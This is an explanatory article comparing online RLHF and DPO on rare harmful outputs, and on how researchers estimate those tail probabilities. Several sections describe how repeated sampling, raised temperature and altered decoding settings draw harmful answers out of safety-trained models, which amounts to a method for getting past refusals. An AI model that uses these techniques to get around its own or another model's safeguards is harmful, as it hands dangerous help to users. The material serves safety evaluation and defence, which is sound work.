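# On-policy reinforcement learning and offline preference optimization: which leaves fewer rare harmful answers?

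## Refusals, sampling and the two ways of training on preferences

A large language model is a neural network that continues text one small piece at a time. Developers first train it on a very large body of writing. In a later stage, called post-training, they teach it to follow instructions and to refuse requests for dangerous help. Much of post-training relies on preferences, which are judgements by people or by another AI system that one response to a prompt is better than another. Developers can use these preferences in two ways. In online reinforcement learning from human feedback (online RLHF), the model generates responses during training, a scoring model rates them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. Offline preference optimization trains the model on a fixed collection of response pairs, each with a preferred and a rejected response. Its best-known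 method is direct preference optimization (DPO).

Either kind of training can produce a model that refuses a harmful request nearly every time, but the exceptions matter at scale. Angell, Singhal and colleagues calculate in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) that a model with a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful output per query will produce about one a day if it receives a million queries daily. Comparing the two kinds of training on answers this rare requires knowing where a model's probabilities come from and how each method changes them.

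### How a model produces a response

A model reads and writes tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given the prompt and the response so far, the network computes a number for every token in the vocabulary, the token's logit. A function named softmax turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one. The software picks one token, appends it to the text and runs the network again, until a special end token comes up or the response reaches a length limit. The probability of a whole response is therefore a product, as Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, write it:

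$$\pi(y \mid x) = \prod_t \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the response, $y_t$ its token at position $t$, and $y_{<t}$ the tokens before that. The policy $\pi$ is the model seen as a probability distribution over responses to a prompt.

Whoever runs the model separately chooses how the software picks each token. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, so each prompt has a single greedy response. Plain sampling draws each token at random according to its probability. Temperature, written $T$, changes those probabilities before the draw by dividing every logit by $T$. Values below 1 sharpen the distribution, and values above 1 flatten it. Top-k sampling keeps only the $k$ most probable tokens, rescales their probabilities and draws from them. Top-p sampling, or nucleus sampling, keeps the smallest set of tokens whose combined probability passes a threshold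 $p$, so the number of candidates varies from step to step. *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2019) introduced top-p sampling because plain sampling lets in a long tail of implausible tokens, which make the text degenerate.

That long tail exists because softmax never outputs an exact zero. *On Decoding Strategies for Neural Text Generators* (2022) makes this point about incoherent text, and it applies equally to harmful text. Under plain sampling, every possible response has some probability, including a full set of bomb-making instructions. Safety training can lower that probability, but not to zero.

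Suppose, as an invented example, that only two first tokens are possible after some harmful prompt, one that begins a refusal (probability 0.999) and one that begins a compliant answer (0.001). At temperature $T = 1$, the compliant token appears once in a thousand samples. At $T = 2$, the odds of 999 to 1 shrink to their square root, about 32 to 1, and the compliant token appears about 3 percent of the time. At $T = 0.5$, the odds are squared, and it appears about once in a million samples. Top-p sampling with $p = 0.95$ and greedy decoding never select it. The network's weights are the same in every case, so the rate of harmful answers depends on the decoding settings as well as the model.

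Howard, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal-Gated Decoding*, measured this effect on real refusals. They took seven models and 2,650 prompts from three benchmarks, recorded which prompts each model refused under greedy decoding, and then sampled ten responses per prompt at higher temperatures. At $T = 2$, a high setting used to get more varied text, the sampled response was still a coherent refusal 91.9 percent of the time on average. Depending on the model, between 14.5 and 38.2 percent of the greedily refused prompts received at least one coherent non-refusal among the ten samples. These figures are not rates of harm, because the benchmarks include harmless prompts that the models should not have refused, and a non-refusal can itself be harmless. The experiment does show that a greedy refusal is weak evidence about the rest of the distribution. Refusal is tail-robust only if harmful answers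 stay rare over many samples and across decoding settings.

### Refusals and harmful completions share one total

For a single harmful prompt, the possible responses divide into sets. One set contains the refusals in all their wordings. Another contains the harmful completions, which are the responses that a stated judge (usually a language model with a scoring rule) classes as giving the harmful help the prompt asks for. Evasive replies, harmless partial answers and gibberish make up the remainder. The probabilities add up to one:

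$$P(\text{refusal}) + P(\text{harmful completion}) + P(\text{other}) = 1$$

The quantity of interest is $P(\text{harmful completion})$, the sum of $\pi(y \mid x)$ over every response in the harmful set. When this sum is small, it is the prompt's tail probability. Angell and colleagues call the same quantity query risk, and they found that it can be substantial even when the greedy response is harmless. Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.6 percent of 313 harmful requests harmfully under greedy decoding, but it answered 74.0 percent of them harmfully at least once in 10,000 samples.

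Because total probability is fixed, any probability that training takes from a harmful completion goes to other responses. The tail shrinks if that probability goes to refusals, but stays the same size if it goes to a harmful completion with slightly different wording, even though the training loss may have improved. The harmful set is also enormous, and its members can each be extremely improbable while their sum is large enough to matter. A method that works one response at a time therefore depends on its effect spreading to responses it never handled. Some spreading is likely, because refusals and compliant answers tend to diverge early. Howard and colleagues base their decoding method on the observation that a few tokens usually suffice to tell whether a model is refusing, and they cite earlier work showing that safety training mainly shapes the first few tokens of the output. A penalty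 on one compliant opening also affects every harmful completion that starts the same way.

### The objective that both methods share

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, describe the standard RLHF pipeline. Developers first fine-tune the pretrained model on good example responses. They then sample pairs of responses from the resulting model and ask people which of the two is better. From these labels they train a reward model, a network that gives a response a score $r(x,y)$. The usual assumption is the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that people prefer $y_w$ to $y_l$ depends only on the difference of the scores:

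$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

The function $\sigma$ is the logistic curve, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. In the last stage, reinforcement learning adjusts the policy to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\, r(x,y) \;-\; \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x) \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

The expectation on the left is the average reward of the model's own responses. The KL term penalizes drift from the reference policy $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, the frozen model from which training starts. It is the reverse KL, which is the log of the ratio of the trained model's probability to the reference policy's, averaged over the trained model's responses. The constant $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty: the reward model is accurate only near the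 responses it learned from, and without a penalty the trained model can collapse onto a single high-scoring answer.

This objective has an exact solution. The best policy takes the reference policy's probability for each response, multiplies it by $\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)$, and rescales so that everything adds up to one:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

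The rescaling constant $Z(x)$ is a sum over all possible responses, and there are far too many to add up, so trainers have to approach the solution indirectly.

Suppose a reference policy gives a harmful completion 1 percent of the time and refuses otherwise, and a reward model scores every refusal one point above every harmful completion. Under the formula, the ideal policy still gives a harmful completion about once in 15,000 answers with $\beta = 0.2$, and about once in 2 million with $\beta = 0.1$. The probability never reaches zero, because the exponential of a finite score is positive. Online RLHF and DPO both aim at this optimum, so if one leaves more harmful answers than the other at the same $\beta$ and with the same preferences, the cause is how closely each approaches the optimum with finite data.

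### PPO and GRPO

*Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced the classic online algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), for simulated robots and video games. When PPO is applied to a language model, each round begins with the current model writing responses to a batch of prompts. The reward model scores each response, and the algorithm subtracts the KL penalty token by token. A second network, the value model, learns to predict the reward from the text so far. The algorithm compares that prediction with what actually followed to calculate the advantage, a measure of how much better or worse things went than expected. It then updates the policy, raising the probability of tokens with a positive advantage and lowering that of tokens with a negative one. After the update, it discards the batch, and the updated model writes a new one.

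Schulman and colleagues wanted to make several passes over each batch without wrecking the policy, so they limited how far an update can go. Write $\rho$ for the ratio of a token's new probability to its probability when the batch was sampled, and $A$ for its advantage. PPO maximises the average of

$$\min\big(\rho A,\; \mathrm{clip}(\rho,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\, A\big)$$

With $\epsilon = 0.2$, a value the PPO paper suggests, a token with a negative advantage stops contributing to the update once its probability has fallen by a fifth. This limit, called clipping, is important for stability. On seven simulated robotics tasks, PPO scored 0.82 on a normalised scale with clipping and −0.39 without clipping or any other penalty. In refusal training, clipping also limits the direct effect of one bad sample. Making a fairly common harmful completion a hundred times less likely normally takes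 many rounds, and the model has to produce that completion, or something like it, again in each round.

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) removes the value model, which is typically about as large as the policy and uses a good deal of memory. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced it for training on mathematics problems. For each prompt, the model generates a group of responses (64 in *DeepSeekMath*). The reward model scores them all, and the advantage of a response is its score minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. The update then uses the same clipped formula as PPO. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that GRPO often uses far more samples per prompt than other RLHF methods, because each response's advantage is calculated entirely by comparison with the rest of its group.

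Suppose 63 of 64 responses to a harmful prompt are refusals that score 1, and the other is a harmful completion that scores 0. By the same arithmetic, the harmful completion gets an advantage of about −7.9 and each refusal gets about +0.13, so training strongly corrects a lone harmful answer in the group. If all 64 responses are refusals with equal scores, every advantage is zero and the group provides no training signal about refusing.

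GRPO also moves the KL penalty from the reward into the loss. Some later work omits this penalty, as *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026) does for mathematical reasoning with tools. Without it, nothing in the objective keeps the model close to its reference policy, and the formula above for the optimum no longer applies.

### DPO

DPO reaches for the same optimum without a reward model and without sampling during training. Its loss, averaged over the pairs in a dataset, is

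$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

where $y_w$ is the preferred response and $y_l$ the rejected one. Rafailov and colleagues derive it by solving the formula for the optimal policy for the reward, which turns out to be $\beta$ times the log ratio of the policy's probability to the reference policy's, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Putting that expression into the Bradley–Terry model makes the prompt term cancel, and what is left is a loss with the policy in it and no separate reward.

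In each training step, the algorithm takes a batch of pairs, computes the probability of both responses under the policy and the reference policy, and adjusts the policy to make the preferred response more likely relative to the other. It gives more weight to pairs that the policy currently ranks in the wrong order. In a safety dataset, $y_w$ might be a refusal and $y_l$ a harmful completion of the same prompt.

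### Who wrote the responses, whether they change, and which loss

PPO and DPO, which people often present as the two options, differ in more than one way. The responses may come from the model being trained, an earlier version of it, or another source. They may stay fixed or change as the model changes. The loss may be PPO's clipped objective, DPO's loss on pairs of responses, or something else.

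Offline preference training can use responses from the model itself or from other models. In the DPO procedure that Rafailov and colleagues outline, the reference policy generates the response pairs. They add that in practice one would like to reuse public datasets, whose responses may come from other models. Training is offline in both cases because the set of responses is fixed once it begins. Pairs generated by the model match its own outputs well at the first training step, but less well at every later step.

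Iterative DPO creates new preference pairs each round. In the version that Xu and colleagues tested, the model generates new responses, a learned reward model labels them, and the model trains on the resulting pairs with the standard DPO loss. The updated model then generates the next batch and serves as the new reference policy. The data grow stale within a round, as they do when PPO makes several passes over one batch, but a round of iterative DPO usually lasts much longer.

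| Method | Who writes the responses | Refreshed during training? | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | The current model | Yes, before each round of updates | Clipped objective; a value model supplies the baseline |
| GRPO | The current model, in groups per prompt | Yes, before each round of updates | Clipped objective; the group average supplies the baseline |
| Iterative DPO | The latest model at the start of each round | Yes, between rounds | DPO loss |
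| DPO on self-generated pairs | The reference policy, before training | No | DPO loss |
| DPO on other models' pairs | Other models | No | DPO loss |

Comparing PPO with DPO on other models' pairs changes every column of the table, and any of those changes could explain a difference in the results. *DeepSeekMath* includes a cleaner test. It fine-tuned a 1.3-billion-parameter model on the model's own correct solutions, using the same loss in two runs. One run used solutions from the starting model, and the other used solutions from the current model. The results were similar early on, when the current model still resembled the starting one, but the run with fresh samples later did clearly better on both mathematics benchmarks. This is evidence that refreshing the samples itself helps, although it concerns average accuracy in mathematics and has no direct bearing on rare answers.

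One method can also mix the columns. *The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) proposes an algorithm that applies the DPO loss to fixed pairs and draws fresh samples from the model only to estimate the reverse KL. It needs these samples because the reverse KL is an average over the trained model's own responses, which a fixed dataset cannot supply.

### The case for online training, and the objection

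The argument that online training should leave fewer rare harmful answers has these premises:

1. A fixed set of pairs constrains the trained model only at the responses in those pairs and at responses close to them.
2. On-policy sampling, which draws responses from the current version of the model, shows the trainer what the model actually says, including harmful completions that resemble nothing in a fixed dataset.
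3. A response that training samples and penalises becomes rarer.

If all of them hold, online training finds and suppresses harmful completions that offline training leaves untouched.

The form of the DPO loss supports the claim about fixed pairs. The loss contains only the probabilities of $y_w$ and $y_l$, so a third response can gain probability while the loss falls. Song and colleagues formalise this by proving that DPO needs much broader coverage from its data than online RLHF does. How much the gap matters for a real network depends on what counts as "close". Networks generalise, so a few thousand rejected harmful completions may lower the probability of millions of others, but the loss does not show how far that effect extends.

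The claim about on-policy sampling holds only if the reward model gives harmful completions low scores. In standard RLHF, that model is trained on a fixed preference dataset, often the same one DPO would use. If it gives an unfamiliar harmful completion a high score, online training will make that completion more common. *DeepSeekMath* describes one remedy, which is to keep retraining the reward model on fresh samples from the policy while replaying some older data. The sampling settings matter too. The *DeepSeekMath* runs drew their training responses with top-p sampling, which cuts off improbable tokens at each step. A safety run that did the same would never sample some of the harmful completions that users could get with plain sampling at $T = 1$.

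A simple objection to the whole argument is that answers too rare to show up in testing are also too rare to show up in training. If a prompt has a 1 in 10,000 chance of producing a harmful response, 64 samples will include at least one about 0.6 percent of the time. *DeepSeekMath* trained on about 144,000 questions, and one pass through that many prompts at 64 responses each would produce about 9.2 million responses. If each response had a one in a million chance of being harmful, the pass would contain about nine harmful responses. Nearly all the prompts would produce none, and the few harmful responses would have only a small effect on the average update.

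Fixed preference pairs can include harmful answers that the model under training would rarely produce. A developer can write such an answer by hand, or take one from a model without safety training, and enter it as the rejected response. Offline training can therefore act directly on rare answers that someone has foreseen, while on-policy training can act on unforeseen answers if they are common enough to appear in its samples.

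Online training can still help a great deal even if the objection is correct. Early in training, when a model may still comply with one harmful request in a hundred, sampling finds plenty of harmful completions, and each round of training makes them rarer. As they become rarer, sampling finds fewer to penalise. The tail probability would therefore probably fall quickly, then level off around the point where harmful completions are too rare to appear in the samples. Any further fall would depend on how far the earlier penalties generalise.

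## How much probability safety-trained models leave on harmful answers

Sampling during training can make harmful answers rarer only until they stop appearing in the samples, so a finished model probably still has a small chance of giving one. A safety benchmark that takes one response per prompt cannot measure that chance. In 2026, several research groups measured it by asking a model the same question thousands of times, or estimated it from fewer samples.

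### The arithmetic of repeated sampling

Let $p$ stand for the tail probability of one prompt under a given judge and given decoding settings. If every response comes from a fresh conversation, the samples are independent, and all $n$ of them are harmless with probability $(1-p)^n$. The chance of at least one harmful answer is therefore

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

For a $p$ of one in 10,000, that chance is 1 percent after 100 samples, 9.5 percent after 1,000, 63 percent after 10,000 and 95 percent after 30,000. For a more common failure, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* that a 1 percent chance per attempt grows to about 60 percent over 90 attempts, even though no attempt is more effective than the first.

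A tester usually works in the other direction, from a run of harmless answers to a limit on $p$. The usual 95 percent limit is the value of $p$ at which a completely clean run would still happen 5 percent of the time. Setting $(1-p)^n = 0.05$ and taking logarithms gives

$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

With 100 clean answers, we can therefore conclude only that $p$ is below about 3 percent, and with 10,000, that it is below about 0.03 percent. Showing that $p$ is below one in a million takes about 3 million clean answers to the same prompt.

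Researchers often report the share of prompts that produced at least one harmful answer in $n$ samples. Prompts whose tail probability $p$ is well above $1/n$ almost always count towards this share, and those with $p$ well below $1/n$ rarely do, so the share roughly equals the fraction of prompts with $p$ above $1/n$. This share can be large even when harmful answers are rare. If every prompt had a $p$ of one in 1,000, almost all prompts would produce at least one harmful answer in 10,000 samples, even though 99.9 percent of the answers would be harmless.

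### Ten thousand answers to each of 313 requests

Angell and colleagues made this count for 313 harmful requests from StrongREJECT, a benchmark of questions that a safe model should refuse. They didn't add jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. They tested five openly available models that their developers had safety-trained. For each request, each model produced one greedy response and then 10,000 samples at temperature 1, or about 3.1 million samples per model. A small language model that StrongREJECT's creators had fine-tuned as a judge gave each answer one of five scores from 0 to 1, and Angell and colleagues counted an answer as harmful if it scored 0.75 or 1.

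| Model | Requests with a harmful greedy answer | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 samples |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

For Olmo-3-7B, the best model in the table, the greedy test flagged one request and repeated sampling flagged about 56. By the rule above, the tail probability was above 1 in 10,000 for roughly three quarters of the requests in Llama-3.1-8B and fewer than a fifth in Olmo-3-7B. Even when a request produced no flagged answer in 10,000 samples, this shows only that its $p$ is below about 3 in 10,000.

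The number of samples also affects which model looks safer. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B tie under greedy decoding. In a smaller test with 100 samples for each of 100 requests, Llama answered 11 percent of the requests harmfully at least once and Qwen 17 percent. Angell and colleagues found that Llama becomes the worse of the two after about 1,000 samples per request, and by 10,000 it is worse by ten percentage points. Qwen apparently has more requests where the probability of a harmful answer is around one in 100, while Llama has more where it is between one in 1,000 and one in 10,000. An experiment that compared two training methods with 100 samples per prompt could therefore misjudge which has the smaller tail. The table does not compare training methods, because the five models differ in developer, size and training.

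### How much of the tail could be judge error

With 10,000 samples per request, the judge has to be extraordinarily accurate. Let $f$ be the share of harmless answers that it wrongly flags and $m$ the share of harmful answers that it misses. The rate it reports for a prompt is then

$$(1-m)\,p + f\,(1-p)$$

Missed harmful answers lower the measured rate in proportion, so a judge that misses a fifth of them turns a $p$ of one in 10,000 into 0.8 in 10,000. False flags add a floor that does not shrink as the model gets safer. If $f$ is one in 10,000, a model that never gives a harmful answer would still have about 63 percent of its requests flagged at least once in 10,000 samples, which is more than double the figure for Phi-4 and almost exactly the figure for Qwen2.5-7B. This judge would correctly label 99.99 percent of harmless answers, and a validation set of a few thousand answers could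 easily contain none of its mistakes.

The table limits how large $f$ can be. If every flag on Olmo-3-7B's answers were false, and the errors fell evenly across requests, the judge's error rate on that model would be about 2 in 100,000. For false flags alone to explain Llama-3.1-8B's 74 percent, the rate would have to be about 13 in 100,000. A single error rate cannot explain both results, so at least part of the difference is either real or due to the judge making more mistakes on one model's style of answer.

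Angell and colleagues do not report comparing the judge with human readers, though they acknowledge that such judges can make mistakes that affect the estimates. They print one flagged answer to a harmful request, in which Llama-3.1-8B introduces an outline, for educational purposes, of how people make a fake passport. The printed text stops before the first step, so readers cannot tell whether the full answer would have helped anyone make one.

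*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports human labels for 6,642 answers that the same judge, the fine-tuned StrongREJECT model, had scored above 0.5. On the five-step scale, this is the same cut-off that Angell and colleagues used. The answers came from four models and included responses to jailbreaks. The labellers counted partial compliance as harmful and did not require the information to be correct. The published counts and percentages contradict each other, with 1,437 harmful answers given as 78 percent of the set and 5,205 harmless ones as 22 percent. About a fifth of the flagged answers were harmless if the percentages are right, and nearly four fifths if the counts are right. The second reading fits a remark in the same passage that the number of answers falls as the harm score rises.

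Neither reading gives $f$, because the labellers saw only flagged answers. Their work measures the judge's precision, the share of its flags that are correct, which depends on how common harmful answers are. If $f$ is one in 10,000, a million answers from a model with a true harmful rate of 1 percent would produce about 10,000 correct flags and 100 false ones, a precision of about 99 percent. With a true rate of one in 100,000, they would produce 10 correct flags and 100 false ones, a precision of about 9 percent. A precision figure from jailbreak tests may therefore be far too high for a well-trained model, whose harmful answers are rare.

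*Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) suggests that judge error does not explain all the harmful answers found by repeated sampling. It corrects its success rates for the judge's precision by estimating the chance that at least one of a prompt's flagged answers is truly harmful. After this correction, repeated sampling still found clearly more harmful answers than a single response did. The correction lowered the rates relatively little because most successful runs contained several flagged answers, and these are unlikely to all be mistakes if the judge's errors are independent. Those runs used jailbreaks, though, and many requests near the edge of Angell and colleagues' table may have had only one or two flagged answers. The errors may also not be independent, since a judge that misreads a model's stock evasive reply can falsely flag many answers to the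 same prompt.

Nguyen and colleagues found that repeated sampling could draw harmful answers to plain requests from Llama 2-7B-Chat, an older model. They sampled 100 responses to each of 50 harmful requests at temperature 0.8. With only one response per request, none of their three evaluation methods found a success. With 100, the share of requests counted as successes was 100 percent by a check that only looked for missing refusal phrases, 80 percent by a trained classifier, and 50 percent by a larger language model using StrongREJECT's scoring instructions. Manual inspection put the share at about 42 percent. Some of the counted responses were incoherent or unrelated to the request.

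Repeated sampling uncovers harmful answers that greedy tests miss, but the percentages for the five models remain uncertain, especially the low ones. Human readers could resolve much of this uncertainty with little work. For Olmo-3-7B, checking one flagged answer for each of about 56 requests would show whether most of its 17.9 percent reflects answers that are actually harmful.

### Temperature and other decoding settings

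Angell and colleagues measured the tail at temperature 1, and other settings would have given other figures. If a compliant opening token has odds of $r$ against a refusing one at temperature 1, its odds at temperature $T$ are $r^{1/T}$. The rarer the token, the more its odds move:

| Odds at $T=1$ | Odds at $T=0.6$ | Odds at $T=2$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.3 |
| 0.001 | 0.00001 | 0.03 |
| 0.000001 | 0.0000000001 | 0.001 |

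Raising the temperature from $T=1$ to $T=2$ makes a fairly common compliant opening about three times as likely relative to refusal, and a one-in-a-million opening a thousand times as likely. Two prompts whose odds of a compliant opening differ by a large factor at $T=1$ can therefore differ by a much smaller factor at $T=2$.

The formula does not apply exactly to a whole response. If a harmful answer needs one improbable token at the start and follows naturally from there, its probability changes roughly as shown in the table. If it needs several improbable tokens, the shift applies to each of them. At high temperatures, more probability also goes to nonsense, which leaves less for coherent answers, both harmful ones and refusals. The net effect can still be more harmful answers. Howard and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which changing only the decoding settings substantially raised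 the rate of harmful answers from safety-trained models.

Lower temperatures and top-p sampling make rare harmful answers less frequent. Llama 3.1 8B defaults to a temperature of 0.6 and a top-p threshold of 0.9, according to Lin, Suri and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Principled LLM Safety Testing*. A user who keeps those defaults should see harmful answers less often than Angell and colleagues' figures for that model imply. However, Lin and colleagues found that for 30 of 128 harmful prompts, the model's safeguards held under the defaults but failed under altered settings. A comparison between training methods therefore needs the same settings for both models, preferably at several temperatures.

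### Importance sampling

Taking 10,000 samples for every prompt is expensive, and for a tail probability of one in a million it is not nearly enough. Importance sampling reduces the cost by drawing responses from a second model, the proposal, that gives harmful answers much more often. It then corrects for the difference. If $q$ is the proposal and $\pi$ the model under test, the estimate from $k$ responses is

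$$\hat p = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{\pi(y_i \mid x)}{q(y_i \mid x)}\, h(y_i), \qquad y_i \sim q(\cdot \mid x)$$

where $h(y_i)$ is 1 if the judge flags the response and 0 otherwise. The ratio is the weight of the response. An answer that the proposal gives 2,000 times as often as the model under test counts for one two-thousandth.

Suppose the tested model answers a request harmfully once in 10,000 times and the proposal does so once in five. In 500 samples, the proposal gives about 100 harmful answers. If each has a weight of 1/2,000, the estimate is $100/(2{,}000 \times 500)$, or one in 10,000. Drawing 500 samples directly from the tested model would most likely have produced no harmful answers.

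The estimate is correct on average as long as the proposal can produce every harmful answer that the tested model can. How reliable a single run is depends on how well the two models match. If the tested model gives a kind of harmful answer that the proposal hardly ever gives, most runs won't sample it and their estimates will be too low. An occasional run will sample it and give it a huge weight, making the estimate far too high. Angell and colleagues therefore make the proposal by altering the tested model so that it refuses less often but otherwise stays close to the original. They use a tenth of the requests to choose the version that should give the steadiest estimates.

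They checked the method by comparing estimates from 1,000 proposal samples with direct counts from 10,000 ordinary samples, and the two agreed closely for most requests. Overall, they estimated that the method needs 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary sampling, with 500 enough to estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000.

This check is less demanding when harmful answers are rare. The comparison leaves out requests for which direct sampling found no harmful answer, and the direct counts are noisy. Ten harmful answers in 10,000 samples give a 95 percent interval from about 5 to 18 in 10,000. A single harmful answer gives an interval from about 0.025 to 5.6 in 10,000, so two estimates that differ by a factor of 200 could both agree with it. The paper also lists much smaller values, including $5 \times 10^{-12}$ for one request to Phi-4, which is too small to confirm by direct sampling.

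Importance sampling does not remove judge error either, because it estimates the rate of flagged answers, including those flagged by mistake. A mistake can even distort the estimate more than it would in direct sampling. In the example above, the proposal refuses four times in five and the tested model almost always refuses, so each refusal has a weight of about 1.25. One false flag on a refusal would add $1.25/500$, or 25 in 10,000, to the estimate, when the true rate is 1 in 10,000.

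### Estimators that do without an unsafe proposal

Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, draw every token from the tested model and save effort by choosing which unfinished answers to continue. They adapted the method, weighted ensemble sampling, from simulations in physics. It works in rounds:

1. The model starts, say, 1,000 answers, each with a weight of 1/1,000.
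2. After a short stretch of text, the algorithm sorts the unfinished answers into groups by how likely they seem to end in harm. It judges this from the model's internal activations at first and from the judge's score later on.
3. It gives each group the same number of continuations, copying answers in small groups and dropping answers from large ones. The total weight of each group stays the same.
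4. The model continues all the answers to the next checkpoint, and the sorting starts again.
5. At the end, the estimate of $p$ is the combined weight of the harmful answers.

If 998 of 1,000 unfinished answers are refusing and two are complying, the algorithm continues 500 of each kind. The 500 complying answers share a weight of 2/1,000, so each counts for 4 in a million. If 100 of them end up harmful and none of the refusals do, the estimate is 4 in 10,000. Liu and colleagues prove that the estimate is correct on average however the algorithm groups the answers, though poor grouping makes it noisier.

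They compared the method with importance sampling on StrongREJECT requests to Llama-3.1-8B, with 1,024 samples per run, five runs per method, and direct counts from 10,000 samples as the reference:

| Type of request | Rate by direct sampling | Error of Angell and colleagues' method | Error of weighted ensemble sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disinformation | 2.59% | 30.9% | 13.9% |
| Hate and harassment | 3.79% | 43.8% | 15.8% |
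| Illegal goods | 0.25% | 128.8% | 25.6% |

Weighted ensemble sampling did better than importance sampling in all three cases, but none of these rates is very small. For the disinformation request, its estimates had a spread of about 0.5 percentage points, which is what direct sampling would give with 1,024 samples. It was clearly better than direct sampling only for the illegal-goods request, where its spread was 0.07 points against about 0.16. The comparison may also understate how well importance sampling can work. An unsafe proposal is meant to give harmful answers more often than the tested model, but the one in these runs gave them slightly less often on the disinformation request, 2.3 percent of the time.

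The rarest event that Liu and colleagues tested was toxic text from a tiny model trained on children's stories. Counting toxic outputs in about a million samples gave a probability of 1.24 in 100,000 for one prompt. Over 40 runs of 14,336 samples each, the average estimate from the best version of their method was within about 1 percent of that figure. The spread across runs was larger than the estimate, so any single run could be badly off. Together, the 40 runs used more than half as many samples as the direct count. Liu and colleagues calculated that the better versions needed about half as many samples as direct sampling for the same accuracy. A version that sorted unfinished answers only by the harm score needed more than twice as many as direct sampling.

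Weighted ensemble sampling draws all its samples from the tested model, so researchers can reuse them with a broader definition of harm. This is useful in work on refusals because definitions of harm change. Liu and colleagues tested this on the story model by widening the definition of toxic text after sampling. Their estimates for the broadest definition were off by 1 to 14 percent, while estimates from Angell and colleagues' method were off by 58 percent because its proposal had concentrated on text that met the original definition.

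Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026) use a third method in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*. Their algorithm cuts an existing answer at a random point, has the model write a new ending, and accepts or rejects the result in a way that favours unusual answers. It samples from the model's own distribution multiplied by an exponential of a score, which is the same form as the ideal RLHF policy. They tested it on another small story model, looking for text with poor readability or an extreme probability. How well it would work on harmful answers is unknown.

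Extrapolating from small samples takes less compute. *The Great Pretender* (2026) describes SABER, a method by Feng and colleagues that assumes the success probabilities of different prompts follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. It fits the curve to a small number of samples per prompt, such as 100, and predicts the share of prompts that will produce at least one harmful answer in a larger number, such as 1,000. The prediction depends on the curve's shape near zero, where 100 samples provide little information. For the many prompts with no harmful answer in 100 samples, the data suggest only that $p$ is below 3 percent. The reversal between Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B shows how much results can change with more samples.

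### Rare answers and rare prompts

All of these methods hold the prompt fixed and look for rare answers to it. A model can also fail on rare prompts, and repeated sampling of one prompt will not reveal that. The overall rate of harmful answers in use combines both:

$$P(\text{harmful answer}) = \sum_x D(x)\, p(x)$$

where $D(x)$ is how often users send prompt $x$ and $p(x)$ is its tail probability. An overall rate of one in 10,000 could mean that every prompt has a $p$ of one in 10,000. It could also mean that one prompt in 10,000 gets a harmful answer every time while the rest never do. Ten thousand samples of a single prompt would probably expose the first model, but would almost certainly pass the second.

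Under greedy decoding, each prompt has one answer, so $p(x)$ is either 0 or 1 and harmful answers are rare only when the prompts that trigger them are rare. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) introduces a method for this case called RareTrap. It generates random 40-token prompts from a fixed distribution, defined partly by a separate small model, and scores the tested model's response to each. If the target behaviour is too rare to measure directly, RareTrap keeps the most extreme tenth of 1,000 prompts, generates variations that are at least as extreme, and repeats the selection. Each round multiplies the estimate by one tenth. For one behaviour of the model Qwen3-14B, 41 percent of the prompts triggered the behaviour after three rounds, so the estimate was $0.1^3 \times 0.41$, or about 4 in 10,000. The search used 3,700 responses.

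Eshra and colleagues estimated the probability of responses of 20,000 tokens or more and of endless repetition, not of harmful answers. Their estimates agreed with direct sampling in the four cases they checked, and they claim accuracy only within the range of those cases. The results depend heavily on the distribution of prompts. For one Nvidia model, the probability of an overlong response fell from 55 percent to 0.9 percent when a different small model defined that distribution. Eshra and colleagues therefore present their figures as a common measure for comparing models and caution against reading them as rates in real use.

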